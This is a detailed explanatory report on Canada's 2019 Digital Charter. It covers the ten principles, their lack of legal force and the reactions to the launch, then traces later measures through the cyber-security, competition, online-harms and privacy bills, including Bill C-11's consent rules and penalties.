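# Canada's Digital Charter of 2019: its ten principles and the bills written to carry them out

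## What the Digital Charter is and what force it has

Canada's Digital Charter is a list of ten principles on data, privacy and life online that the Canadian government published on 21 May 2019. The federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) wrote the text, and its minister at the time, Navdeep Bains, presented it in a speech to the Empire Club of Canada, a speakers' forum in Toronto. The principles include internet access for everyone, control over personal data, fair competition, secure elections and penalties for companies that break the rules.

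The Digital Charter's ten principles are a statement of policy that Parliament did not enact and no court can enforce. The law firm Aird & Berlis wrote in *Canada's New Digital Charter And What This Means For PIPEDA* (2019) that the Charter had no legal status or force, and that the government would have to revise existing statutes to put the principles into effect.

### PIPEDA and the Privacy Commissioner in 2019

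The government mainly had in mind the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (PIPEDA), passed in 2000. PIPEDA governs what organizations do with information about identifiable people in the course of commercial activity. It does not cover federal departments, which are subject to the Privacy Act, or journalism, art and purely personal uses. Unusually, its main duties are in an appendix, Schedule 1, which Parliament adopted from a voluntary industry code. They are set out as ten "fair information principles" on matters such as consent, security safeguards and people's access to their own records. Section 5 requires organizations to comply with the schedule, but makes any sentence containing the word "should" only a recommendation.

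The law professor Michael Geist noted in *The Foundation of Canada's Digital Charter* (2019) that the government department ISED, in its paper on privacy reform, treated it as odd that the core rules were in a schedule and written in non-legal language.

The Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer of Parliament, oversees PIPEDA. Daniel Therrien, who held the post in 2019, could investigate complaints, publish findings and recommend changes. He could not fine companies or order them to do anything, and he had no general power to inspect their practices just to check that they obeyed the law.

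Less than four weeks before the launch, Therrien and his counterpart in British Columbia reported that Facebook had broken federal and provincial privacy law. Their investigation concerned a personality-quiz app on Facebook whose data reached Cambridge Analytica, a firm involved in American political campaigns. About 300,000 people worldwide had installed the app. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Facebook refuses to address serious privacy deficiencies despite public apologies* (2019), this potentially exposed the information of some 87 million others, more than 600,000 of them Canadians. Facebook disputed the findings, declined the recommendations and refused to submit to audits over the next five years. Therrien (2019), in *Remarks by Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding the Facebook/Cambridge-Analytica investigation*, called it untenable that a company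 could dismiss his office's legal findings as "mere opinions". His remaining option was to ask the Federal Court for an order.

Bains based the case for the Digital Charter on trust, and the Facebook affair and data breaches were among the reasons to think that Canadians were losing it. Two days after the launch, Therrien (2019) said in *Reforming Canada’s privacy laws* that breach reports to his office had risen more than fivefold since November 2018. Reporting became mandatory that month, which must explain part of the rise, but he also pointed to serious failings at the credit bureau Equifax.

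The third worry was terrorist content online. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live. In mid-May Canada joined the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge by governments and technology companies to act against such content. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced the coming charter the same week, in *Prime Minister Trudeau delivers a keynote address at VivaTech in Paris, France*. In *An Armchair Discussion on the Future of Data in the Digital Economy*, Bains (2019) asked how Canadians could believe in the good of the online world after a video like that had gone viral.

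People disagreed from the first day about what the Charter was for, because Trudeau had stressed hate and disinformation while most of the detailed proposals concerned personal data. Geist argued that its foundation was data rules rather than content regulation, and the accompanying package supports this.

### The consultations and the launch

The principles came out of the National Digital and Data Consultations, which Bains opened on 19 June 2018 and ran until October. He appointed six "digital innovation leaders" to hold discussions around the country: an investment executive, a computer scientist, a university director of entrepreneurship, a data lawyer, the founder of a management firm and the former head of MaRS, a Toronto innovation hub. Judging by their listed posts, none came from a consumer or civil-liberties group. The leaders and Bains held 30 roundtables in total on three themes: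 skills, business innovation, and privacy and trust.

ISED's *Canada’s Digital Charter in Action*, the action plan that accompanied the principles, reports that participants found long privacy policies inadequate as a basis for consent. They also wanted to be able to move their data between companies and to see PIPEDA modernized without undue cost to small firms. In his submission, Therrien asked for "enforceable rights" and the power to fine, according to The Logic's *Federal privacy commissioner says government ‘slow to act’ on legal framework*. The Digital Charter contained no enforceable rights, and stronger powers for his office appeared only among the proposals for a future law.

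Sources differ on how many people took part. ISED's web page *Canada's Digital Charter* lists more than 550 people at the 30 roundtables and 1,900 ideas sent in through the website and online platforms. The action plan lists more than 1,950 written responses through much the same channels. Murad Hemmadi (2019), in *Breaking down Ottawa's new digital charter*, reported 536 roundtable participants and 1,293 email submissions, based on internal documents that the news site The Logic obtained through an access-to-information request.

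The two attendance figures measure roughly the same thing and roughly agree, though Hemmadi's should, if anything, be larger because it also includes sessions with senior officials. For written submissions, ISED counted ideas or responses that arrived online, while Hemmadi counted emails, and neither explains whether the larger total includes the emails. The gap between 1,293 and 1,900 is therefore not evidence that the government inflated its numbers.

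ISED's action plan introduces the principles as a "draft" that "may still evolve over time". The wording did not change: ISED's page has the same text that the law firm McCarthy Tétrault reproduced at the launch in *Canadian Government Announces New Digital Charter* (2019).

The official news release, the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces Canada’s Digital Charter* (2019), lists what came out with the principles:

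- the action plan, and a short summary sheet;
- proposals to reform PIPEDA;
- a Canadian Statistics Advisory Council, to advise on the national statistical system;
- a Canadian Data Governance Standardization Collaborative, to coordinate technical standards for handling data;
- a letter from Bains to the Commissioner of Competition, asking the Competition Bureau to work with ISED on whether competition law was keeping up with digital markets.

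In the speech, Bains added a review of the Statistics Act, an update of the Privacy Act and a look at open banking, which would let customers move their financial data between providers. The package contained no bill. Even the PIPEDA proposals were a discussion paper, with "possible options" and questions for comment, according to CAN-TECH Law's *Federal government unveils “Digital Charter” for trust in the digital age* (2019).

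### A charter without rights

Despite its name, the Digital Charter has none of the legal force of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which has been part of the constitution since 1982. Under the 1982 charter, a person whose rights a government has infringed can take that government to court, and judges can strike down a law that conflicts with the charter unless the government shows that the limit on rights is reasonable.

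Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, raised the point within days in *Digital Charter or Chart*, a podcast interview with Geist. Scassa said that a charter confers rights and entitlements, often ones that people can act on. This document stated that Canadians should have universal access, not that they have a right to it. She suggested calling it a digital "chart", a roadmap for making policy. She added that the ten principles include control and consent but not a right to privacy. The constitutional Charter does not fill the gap, since its main privacy protection is against unreasonable search and seizure, and it binds governments, not companies.

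The Charter's ten principles can also be confused with the ten fair information principles in PIPEDA's Schedule 1. The matching number is a coincidence. The Schedule 1 principles are narrower, covering only the handling of personal information, but they are part of a statute and companies must follow them.

The Minister of Justice has to prepare a "Charter Statement" for every government bill, and these statements concern only the constitutional Charter. The statement for the first bill named after the Digital Charter, the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-11* (2020), reviews the bill against the constitutional guarantees on search and seizure, free expression and the rights of people charged with offences. It does not cover the Digital Charter's ten principles.

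Suppose that in June 2019 a shopper in Ontario gives a retailer a phone number for deliveries, and later learns that the retailer sold it to an advertiser. Under the third principle of the Digital Charter, Canadians are to have control over who uses their personal data and for what purposes. But no office takes complaints under the Digital Charter, no judge can apply it, and the retailer has no duty under it.

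Under PIPEDA, the same shopper has a claim. The retailer collected the number in the course of business, so Schedule 1 applies and the sale needed consent. Consent is valid only if the retailer's customers could reasonably be expected to understand what they were agreeing to, and someone who gives a number for a delivery has hardly agreed to its sale. The shopper can complain to the Privacy Commissioner, who can compel the retailer to produce records and then issues a report of findings. If the retailer accepts the report's recommendations, the matter may end there.

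The retailer can refuse, as Facebook did, because the report is not binding. The shopper or the commissioner may then apply to the Federal Court, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *How to apply for a Federal Court hearing under PIPEDA* explains. Only the court can order the retailer to change its practices or award damages. Geist described this as starting from scratch, with only a finding that the complaint was well founded. The process could also be slow. In May 2019, Therrien had more than 300 complaints that were over a year old. The Digital Charter neither replaced nor shortened this legal route.

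Any force the Digital Charter had was over the government's own later decisions. According to the transcript of his speech, Bains presented ten principles "against which all future government policies, programs and legislation will be tested", a claim commentators often repeat. MobileSyrup's *Innovation Minister announces Digital Charter, details 10 principles to combat online extremism*, which drew on a copy of the speech, has the same line without the word "future".

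The written documents make a weaker commitment than Bains's speech. ISED's summary sheet, also titled *Canada's Digital Charter*, says only that the principles "will help guide" federal work. Bains named nobody to run the test, described no method for it and attached no consequence to failing it. In September 2020, a briefing note for the heritage minister, Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2020), still described the Digital Charter as the standard for measuring privacy law, competition rules and all government programs. A statute requires the check against the constitutional Charter, and the minister tables the resulting document in the House of Commons. Bains's test had no such legal basis, so it amounted to a voluntary commitment by the government.

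### Reactions to the launch

Most of the early criticism was about timing. National Observer reported in *Canada seeks to reform competition and privacy rules in Digital Charter* (2019) that Parliament had four weeks left before the summer and that a federal election was five months away. Bains had promised "clear, meaningful penalties" without specifying their size. When pressed on stage, he mentioned a percentage of revenue but gave no rate.

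Scassa thought the Charter "almost like a political platform", and CAN-TECH Law, the association of Canadian technology lawyers, called it more of an election platform than an action plan. "It's talk. It's for show," Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, said in iNFOnews' *Privacy expert Ann Cavoukian*. She supported the contents but objected that the government had signalled some of the ideas in February 2018 and could have legislated while it still had time. A member of Bains's staff replied that the government had updated one privacy law the year before and planned to do more.

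Brenda McPhail of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association told Reuters that solid legal safeguards were missing, and that giving people more control over their data was no substitute for them. Global News carried the story as *Canada’s Digital Charter not strong enough to soothe privacy concerns* (2019).

Business groups were milder. Ben Bergen of the Council of Canadian Innovators told Hemmadi that members welcomed the government's concern but that more work was needed before data rules served Canada's economy. Goldy Hyder of the Business Council of Canada called the announcement a step in the right direction and asked for more consultation. Lawyers were still divided in October. In CBA National's *Digital rights and wrongs*, Bill Hearn, a regulatory lawyer in Toronto, summed up the critics' view as "There are no new rights here", but he also saw a step in the right direction. Chantal Bernier,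 a former interim Privacy Commissioner, thought the principles were an excellent reflection of the privacy debate.

Bains did not really dispute the point about timing. He had told The Logic in April that the plan would "require another mandate to execute". After the launch, he conceded that there was "very limited runway" for legislation and said he hoped to put the proposals in the party's platform. He also defended keeping the text general, telling the Empire Club that it was a principles-based approach and that being too prescriptive risked unintended consequences.

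That reasonably answers the charge of vagueness, since a list covering broadband, elections and competition law could hardly specify fines. It answers concerns about the timetable less well, because Bains had also promised "a very clear timeline of the legislative agenda" in April, and on launch day an ISED official told reporters that there was no specific deadline for legislation.

After the Liberals won a second mandate in October 2019, Trudeau instructed ministers to advance the Digital Charter and to establish "a new set of online rights", including data portability and the ability to withdraw consent to the sale of data. This instruction tends to support Scassa's reading, since the government would not have needed to establish these rights if it had already conferred them. The government introduced the first bill, Bill C-11, in November 2020, eighteen months after the speech.

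ISED has never formally withdrawn the Digital Charter, but its website is inconsistent about whether the Charter is current. One copy of the main page, *Canada's Digital Charter*, carries an "Archived" banner, as does the action plan, with a notice that the material is kept for reference and has not been updated since it was archived. Another copy of the main page had no such banner in July 2026. Both copies still describe Bill C-27 (2022) as proposed legislation, although it lapsed in January 2025.

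## The ten principles and what was done about each

Each of the ten principles on ISED's website is a heading followed by one sentence. Five of the sentences are about what Canadians "will" have or be able to do, three begin with "The Government of Canada will", and only one mentions digital platforms. The table gives the main words of each promise, the party that would have to keep it, and the form of the wording.

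| Principle | Promise | Who must keep it | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Universal Access | Every Canadian "will have equal opportunity to participate in the digital world", with the tools they need: access, connectivity, literacy and skills | Nobody named; in practice the government | Assurance |
| 2. Safety and Security | Canadians will be able to count on the "integrity, authenticity and security" of their services. They "should feel safe online" | Nobody named; in practice service providers and government | Assurance, then a weaker "should" |
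| 3. Control and Consent | Canadians "will have control over" the data they share, who uses it and why, and will "know that their privacy is protected" | Nobody named; in practice whoever holds the data | Assurance |
| 4. Transparency, Portability and Interoperability | Canadians will get "clear and manageable access to their personal data". They "should be free to share or transfer it without undue burden" | Nobody named; in practice whoever holds the data | Assurance, then a weaker "should" |
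| 5. Open and Modern Digital Government | Canadians will be able to use "modern digital services" from the federal government that are "secure and simple to use" | Government | Assurance |
| 6. A Level Playing Field | The government "will ensure fair competition in the online marketplace", to help Canadian businesses grow and affirm Canada's digital leadership, while protecting consumers from "market abuses" | Government | Undertaking, close to a duty |
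| 7. Data and Digital for Good | The government "will ensure the ethical use of data", in order to create value, promote openness and improve lives in Canada and abroad | Government | Undertaking, close to a duty |
| 8. Strong Democracy | The government "will defend freedom of expression". It will also guard against "online threats and disinformation designed to undermine" elections and democratic institutions | Government | Undertaking, close to a duty |
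| 9. Free from Hate and Violent Extremism | Canadians "can expect" that platforms "will not foster or disseminate" material of three kinds: hate, violent extremism and criminal content | Platforms | Expectation |
| 10. Strong Enforcement and Real Accountability | "Clear, meaningful penalties" for breaking the "laws and regulations that support these principles" | Nobody named; in practice Parliament, regulators and courts | Assurance |

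None of the ten sentences contains the word "right". The sentences for principles 3 and 4 don't mention companies, though companies hold much of the data concerned. Principle 9 mentions platforms, but only to describe what Canadians can expect of them.

### What the wording leaves open

The promise in principle 4 depends on the phrase "without undue burden". A burden could be a fee, a month's delay, or a file that no other company's software can open, and ISED gave no standard for when any of these becomes undue. A company could also argue that the cost of building an export tool is an undue burden on it, although the principle seems to concern burdens on Canadians.

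The heading of principle 4 names both portability and interoperability, which are different ideas. Portability means that a person can move data from one service to another, such as photographs from one social network to a rival. Interoperability means that the two services work together, so that someone who has moved to the rival can still exchange messages with friends on the old network. The sentence under the heading covers access and transfer but not interoperability. In the action plan, ISED mostly used "interoperability" to mean the compatibility of privacy rules and data-sharing arrangements between provinces and countries.

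Principle 5 has a similar gap. Its heading includes the word "Open", but the sentence under it covers only services that are modern, secure and simple. A government could meet the principle without publishing any data about its own work.

Principle 7 commits the government to "ensure" the ethical use of data, but it does not define "ethical use," and ISED appointed nobody to judge it. The commitment is not limited to the government's own data, so read literally, it makes the government responsible for how every company in the country uses data. In 2019 the related measures were mostly research funding and international cooperation on artificial intelligence. Binding AI rules were first proposed in 2022, in Bill C-27's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

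In principle 9, "foster" and "disseminate" set very different standards. On a natural reading, a platform fosters hate when its design encourages it, for example when a recommendation system pushes hateful posts to people who did not look for them. A platform disseminates a post by displaying it to the public. Read literally, "disseminate" would require that no hateful post ever appear, which no large service could achieve without checking everything before publication. The principle also does not define "hate", and "criminal content" could include anything from terrorist propaganda to a fraudulent advertisement.

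Under principle 10, penalties apply only to breaches of the laws that support the principles, so principle 10 has no force without legislation. The government put most of its detailed proposals for principles 3, 4 and 10 into the privacy bills.

### Internet access, cyber security and digital government

For principle 1, the action plan set a target of connecting every home and business by 2030 at 50 megabits per second for downloads and 10 for uploads. In 2019, 16% of households lacked high-speed service that met the government's objectives. ISED expected C$5 billion to C$6 billion in new investment. Connect to Innovate, a C$500 million program, was already bringing high-capacity lines to more than 900 rural and remote communities, 190 of them Indigenous.

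The target and the money came from the federal budget of March 2019, two months before the Digital Charter, so the principle did not produce them. The telecommunications regulator had already adopted the 50/10 speeds as its objective in 2016. The main later measure is the Universal Broadband Fund, which opened to applicants in November 2020 and subsidizes networks in rural and remote areas. The 2030 deadline is at least three years away.

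The target also doesn't measure affordability, which is part of the promise. People told ISED in the consultations that price was a persistent problem, and the action plan ranked Canada among the most expensive G7 countries for many telecommunications services. A household that could get a 50/10 connection but not afford it would still count towards the target, though it would hardly have an "equal opportunity to participate".

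Under principle 2, ISED listed the National Cyber Security Strategy of 2018. The action plan also cited 2019 budget money for protecting critical infrastructure. The first attempt at legislation, Bill C-26 (2022), lapsed with the previous Parliament, and the government reintroduced it in 2025, largely unchanged, as Bill C-8, according to the law firm Osler. Bill C-8 received royal assent on 15 June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's official publications record (2026).

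The law has two parts. One makes security an objective of the Telecommunications Act and allows the government to compel action against threats to the telecommunications system. The other requires designated operators in finance, telecommunications, energy and transport to protect their critical computer systems and report significant incidents. The telecommunications part took effect at once, but most of the operators' duties will not apply until cabinet orders bring them into force, and regulations must still set many of the details. Even when fully in force, the law will cover only the infrastructure behind essential services, which is narrower than the "services they use" in principle 2.

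The Government of Canada (2026) did not mention the Digital Charter in its news release on the new law. It traced the framework to C$144.9 million in the 2019 budget, apparently the same commitment that ISED included in its action plan. Principle 2 and Bill C-8 therefore most likely match because both drew on that earlier budget decision.

For principle 5, the one-page ISED summary sheet lists the Canadian Digital Service, a federal team that helps departments build online services, and the Directive on Open Government. Both predate the Digital Charter. The government has pursued this principle mainly through administration. In 2023 it moved the Canadian Digital Service into the department responsible for Service Canada, the main place people go for pensions and employment insurance. As with other principles, the Digital Charter provides no way to judge whether the government has succeeded,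 because it has no test for "modern" or "simple".

### Competition and elections

Principle 6 came with a letter from Bains to the Commissioner of Competition. According to Matthew Jacobs and Daniel Roth of the law firm Stewart McKelvey, Bains wrote that practices favouring competition and consumers would be key to growing small digital firms and rebuilding consumer confidence. They also reported early doubts about whether the Charter could be effective in a market driven by "monopoly players".

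Parliament went on to amend the Competition Act three times, and all three sets of amendments are law:

- In June 2022 it raised the maximum penalties. It also allowed the Competition Tribunal to weigh network effects and consumer privacy when deciding whether a dominant firm had abused its position.
- In December 2023 it repealed the efficiencies defence, which had let a merger that harmed competition go ahead if the savings were large enough.
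- In June 2024 it created a presumption against mergers that lead to high market shares, and made it easier for private parties to bring cases.

The reference to network effects and privacy in the 2022 amendments fits principle 6 especially well, because these matter most in digital markets. But Parliament passed the changes within a budget bill, a bill on housing and groceries and a bill implementing a fiscal update. None of these has the Digital Charter in its title, unlike Bill C-11 (2020) and Bill C-27 (2022). The best evidence of a connection comes from the letter and the 2020 briefing note in which Canadian Heritage included competition rules among the things the government would measure against the Digital Charter. These documents show that the government linked competition rules to the Charter early on, but not that the amendments would have been different without the principle.

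In Principle 6, the government promises both fair competition and the growth of Canadian businesses. These aims can conflict, because a rule that favoured a Canadian firm over a better foreign rival would help the Canadian firm grow but make competition less fair.

For principle 8, the summary sheet lists "Protecting Democracy", the government's name for the safeguards it had announced in January 2019 for that year's federal election. A law of December 2018 already required large platforms to keep public registries of political advertisements. The most important later statute is the *Countering Foreign Interference Act* (Bill C-70), which became law in June 2024. It created offences for covert conduct on behalf of foreign states and provided for a public registry of people who try to influence Canadian politics for them. The act covers the part of principle 8 on threats to elections, though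 again its title does not mention the Digital Charter. It targets hidden foreign activity rather than false claims as such, so a Canadian who openly posts an invented story about a polling station is outside its main purpose.

### Online hate and Bill C-34 (2026)

ISED listed one measure under principle 9, the Christchurch Call. Among other voluntary commitments, companies agree to be more open about how they moderate content, and governments agree to enforce laws against terrorist material.

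In 2020, Canadian Heritage described the Digital Charter and privacy reform as parts of a "whole of government strategy to address online harms". The strategy also included planned rules requiring social media platforms to take down illegal content, including hate speech and extremist content, within 24 hours. This is the clearest official link between the Digital Charter and later work on online hate.

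Two bills then failed. Bill C-36 (2021), unrelated to the 2026 privacy bill with the same number, dealt with hate speech in criminal and human rights law. It lapsed within two months, when Parliament dissolved for an election. Bill C-63 (2024) was broader. According to a Department of Justice Canada overview, its first part would have made social media services accountable for reducing exposure to seven kinds of harmful content. Other parts, according to the Parliament of Canada's summary, would have created a new hate crime offence and treated online hate speech as a form of discrimination. The bill lapsed in January 2025, along with Bill C-27 (2022).

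The government then split the subject between two bills. It put the criminal law into Bill C-9, the *Combatting Hate Act*, which Parliament passed in June 2026, according to *Canada recognizes noose as hate symbol* (Niari, 2026). *Bill C-9 presents uncertain terrain for religious Canadians* (Amundson, 2026) gives 18 July as the date the act came into force. The government put the duties of platforms into Bill C-34 (2026), the *Safe Social Media Act*, introduced on 10 June 2026. The digital-rights group OpenMedia, in *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026), found that the bill repeats much of the first part of Bill C-63 (2024) but could reach many more services, including cloud storage, gaming and message boards.

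The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) places its main duties on social media and chatbot services with more users than a threshold that cabinet will set, and on smaller ones that cabinet designates because they pose a significant risk. Social media services must take adequate measures to reduce the risk that users will see content in seven categories: intimate images shared without consent, sexual victimization of children, incitement of children to self-harm, bullying of children, hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorism or violent extremism. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the duties. The government also plans to give the regulator a privacy role, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*.

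Under the bill, content is hateful only if it expresses detestation or vilification of a person or group on a ground of discrimination that human rights law prohibits, such as race or religion. It must also be likely, in its context, to stir up such detestation or vilification.

Platforms would not have to remove such content. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* lists limits on sharing, warnings and flagging as examples of acceptable measures. Platforms would have to remove content within 24 hours in only two of the seven categories: the sexual victimization of children and intimate images shared without consent. The bill contains no general duty to search for harmful content and exempts private messages. In 2020 the government planned to have hate removed within a day, but the 2026 bill would require platforms to reduce the risk from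 it. That is closer to "will not foster" than to "will not disseminate", and it is the more realistic promise. Disinformation is not among the seven categories, though platforms would have to label certain AI-generated content.

The bill's purpose clause does not mention the Digital Charter. The Government of Canada's official overview, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, does not mention it either, and credits public consultations, citizens' assemblies and an expert group that met from March to May 2026. The highlights page points to similar laws in the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia. Jacobs and Roth noted in 2019 that Britain's own Digital Charter that spring included a statutory duty of care for companies over harmful content. Canada's charter did not include such a duty. The design of Bill C-34 seems to draw more on these foreign models than on principle 9.

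The bill is before the House of Commons heritage committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which ones pass.

### Free expression against freedom from hate

Suppose a user posts that the followers of a religion are parasites who are ruining the country. The post does not call for violence and falls short of the criminal offence of promoting hatred. The platform removes it.

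Under principle 9, the platform has done what Canadians "can expect". Principle 8 is harder to apply because it is a promise by the government to defend free expression. If "defend" means only that the government will not censor people, a company's own decision to remove a post does not affect the promise. If it means that the government will protect people's ability to speak online, including against the companies that control the main forums, the removal conflicts with that promise, and the two principles require opposite results. The text allows both readings. Neither the main page nor the action plan ranks the principles, and nothing suggests the numbering sets an order of priority.

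The conflict is sharper if the platform removes the post because it fears a fine. Critics of Bill C-34 worry that a company facing penalties of many millions of dollars might remove posts the law would not ban, which MediaPolicy.ca calls "censorship-by-proxy". The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a legal advocacy group, argues that the bill restricts constitutionally protected expression and that its category of hateful content is vague. The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained* warns that the bill may be the greatest threat to free speech in decades.

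The government answers that nobody can be jailed under the bill and that it does not require the removal of hate speech. Taylor Owen of McGill University went further at committee, asking Conservative members, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?" That is a good reply to complaints about demotion, where a platform leaves a post up but stops recommending it, but it does not address removal, which a cautious company could still choose under the bill.

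Conservatives want to replace the bill's definition with the stricter criminal standard, which requires "intense and extreme" hatred. The regulator could then penalize platforms over fewer posts, so platforms would have less incentive to remove doubtful ones. A platform could still remove the post about parasites if its own rules forbid it.

Bill C-34 creates a second conflict, between safety under principle 2 and control over personal data under principle 3. The government intends to bar under-16s from holding accounts on certain social media services until each service wins an exemption by showing that it protects children. According to MediaPolicy.ca, platforms could clear most adults by checking their search and posting history, but anyone close to 16 would need photo identification or a face scan. The regulator might not yet be running when the ban begins. *Has the Government Read Its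 Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that a Conservative member cited a government estimate of 12 to 18 months or more before the regulator could be appointed and issue rules. People could therefore hand over sensitive data to use a service that is later exempted. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised the committee to delay the ban until the regulator can assess the services' safety plans, which would ease the conflict but also delay the protection.

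There is a good case for leaving such conflicts to legislation. A general ranking of the principles would have been crude. If free expression always came first, principle 9 would mean little for lawful speech, and if freedom from hate came first, the government could justify suppressing a great deal of that speech. Parliament can write a statute that treats a child abuse image differently from an insulting post, as Bill C-34 does. Witnesses can challenge the draft, and courts can later test the law against the constitutional Charter, which no ranking in a policy document could override.

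The argument against leaving the principles unranked is that they are then of little use as the test for new laws that Bains described. A minister can defend a strict bill under principle 9 and a lenient one under principle 8, so almost any bill passes the test. Deferring the choice between them also left platforms to set their own rules for more than seven years, and legislation may defer it again. The purpose clause of Bill C-34 pairs the reduction of harmful content with the words "while respecting their freedom of expression", but the bill leaves much of the balancing to the regulator and the companies. Geist counts dozens of key issues that the bill leaves to future regulations. One member of Parliament defended this by saying that settling them all in the bill would take 1,500 pages, which Geist found implausible.

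## Consent, control and penalties in three privacy bills

*Strengthening Privacy for the Digital Age*, ISED's May 2019 discussion paper on PIPEDA, was the starting point for most of what the government later proposed under principles 3 (control and consent), 4 (transparency, portability and interoperability) and 10 (enforcement).

### The 2019 proposals

ISED criticized PIPEDA mainly for leaving too much of the work to individuals. The law professor Daniel Solove calls this "privacy self-management." People must read each company's policy, work out where their data will go and decide whether to agree, but most have neither the time nor the legal training to do so.

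ISED proposed that companies ask for consent less often but more clearly. They would have to explain in standardized, plain language how they meant to use the data and who else would get it, and they could not bundle consent into a contract. In exchange, they would no longer need consent for "standard business practices", such as providing a service, checking a customer's identity or sharing data with a contractor that processes it. Consent would remain for the uses with the biggest impact on people.

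The paper also proposed giving people the right to direct a company to send their data to another company in a standard digital format, where one existed, and to ask a company to delete information they had provided. Companies would have to tell people about automated decision-making and the factors involved, and explain the logic when a decision had a serious impact. For research, ISED suggested data trusts, in which an independent third party manages access to a pool of data. Researchers could use the data without consent once the trust had removed identifying details.

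ISED was cautious about enforcement. It proposed giving the Privacy Commissioner "circumscribed" powers to order a company to stop using data or to preserve records. Fines would rise substantially, but the Commissioner would still have to refer cases to the Attorney General. ISED noted that nobody had used PIPEDA's existing fines in nearly 20 years. It left administrative monetary penalties, which need no criminal conviction, for further study, and asked whether they would require a tribunal.

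### Bill C-11 (2020)

Bains introduced Bill C-11 on 17 November 2020. Its main part, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules. Three Library of Parliament analysts, Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2020), explained the bill's provisions to members of Parliament in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-11*.

Section 15 kept consent as the default. For consent to be valid, a company would have to state five things in plain language: the purpose, the method, the reasonably foreseeable consequences, the type of information, and the names or types of any third parties that might receive it. PIPEDA has no such list and requires only that people could reasonably be expected to understand what they are consenting to.

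Section 18 let a company collect or use an individual's information without their knowledge or consent for certain business activities, if a reasonable person would expect it and the company was not trying to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions. These activities included anything necessary to supply a product the individual had requested, as well as activities for which getting consent would be "impracticable" because the company had no direct relationship with the individual.

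In the earlier example of the shopper who gives a retailer a phone number for deliveries, section 18 would have let the retailer use the number to arrange the delivery without asking. The section covered collection and use but not disclosure to others, so the retailer would have needed consent under section 15 to sell the number to an advertiser. It would also have had to tell the shopper that advertisers might receive the number.

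Section 55 would let the shopper have the number deleted, unless a legal requirement or the reasonable terms of a contract prevented it. The retailer would also have to notify its service providers, such as a delivery firm, and get confirmation that they had deleted the number too. It would not have to notify an advertiser that had bought the number, because the advertiser is not a service provider. In 2019, ISED proposed that companies pass on deletions to every organization that had received the data.

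Sections 62 and 63 covered automated decision systems, which included simple rule-based software as well as machine learning. Companies would have to publish a general account of any use that could have a significant impact on people. If a system made a prediction, recommendation or decision about someone, that person could ask for an explanation, including how the company had obtained the information used, but could not demand that a human reconsider the result.

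The right to move data, in section 72, would have had no effect until cabinet created "data mobility frameworks" by regulation. A company would then have had to transfer a person's data to another company only if both came under such a framework. The right covered information that a company had collected from the person, which seems to leave out any profile the company had built itself. ISED had raised the question of such profiles in 2019 without settling it.

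The bill did not include data trusts. The nearest equivalent was section 39, which allowed companies to give de-identified data to hospitals, universities and government institutions, among others, for "socially beneficial" purposes.

The bill went further on enforcement than the discussion paper. After an inquiry, the Privacy Commissioner could order a company to comply with the law, and the order could have the force of a Federal Court order. The Commissioner could only recommend penalties to a new Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal, which would decide whether to impose them and would hear appeals against the Commissioner's findings and orders. Section 106 would also let individuals sue for damages.

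The argument for a tribunal was that it would help keep the process fair. ISED had asked in 2019 how to do this if the office that advised companies also gained stronger powers to punish them. Others objected that a tribunal would add delay. At the committee hearings on Bill C-27 (2022), which kept the tribunal, one witness expected it to review each case again before the company went to court, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. That concern has some weight, since slow court proceedings were already one of PIPEDA's main faults.

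Bill C-11 (2020) lapsed on 15 August 2021, when Parliament dissolved for an election.

### The size of the penalties

Under Bill C-11 (2020), the tribunal could impose a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of a company's gross global revenue, whichever was higher. For offences, which require prosecution, the maximum fine was the higher of C$25 million and 5% of that revenue.

A company with C$2 billion in revenue would therefore face a penalty of up to C$60 million or a fine of up to C$100 million. For a company with C$100 million in revenue, the percentages come to C$3 million and C$5 million, so the limits would be the fixed amounts of C$10 million and C$25 million.

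The fixed amounts set the maximum penalty for companies with revenue below about C$333 million and the maximum fine for those with revenue below C$500 million. They could be harsh on small firms, since C$25 million is a quarter of annual revenue for a company that takes in C$100 million. But these are maximums, and the tribunal would have to consider a company's ability to pay. It could not penalize a company that had exercised due diligence to prevent the violation.

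PIPEDA's maximum fine is C$100,000, a thousandth of what the larger company could face under the bill. The fine applies only to a few offences, such as knowingly failing to report a serious data breach or obstructing the Commissioner, and does not cover selling a phone number without consent.

The Government of Canada's (2026) backgrounder on Bill C-36 gives the same maximum penalties as in 2020, both as amounts and as percentages. According to Insurance Business' *New federal privacy bill imposes penalties and data duties on insurers*, the limit on administrative penalties covers all the contraventions found in a single investigation, so a company found to have broken five rules would not face five separate maximums.

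### Therrien's objection to the consent rules

Therrien, still Privacy Commissioner in 2020, objected that the first bill allowed new commercial uses of data without consent and did not require those uses to respect privacy rights. In a statement that Charland and colleagues quote, he said the purpose clause "gives equal weight to privacy and the commercial interests of organizations", as PIPEDA's did. The analysts also found the purpose essentially unchanged from PIPEDA's.

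ISED had already given the government's best reply in 2019, when it warned of "consent fatigue", in which people who face constant requests click through them without reading. If companies stop asking about uses that nearly everyone would consider reasonable, people may pay more attention to the requests that matter. The Privacy Commissioner's office had itself acknowledged that consent might not be feasible in some circumstances.

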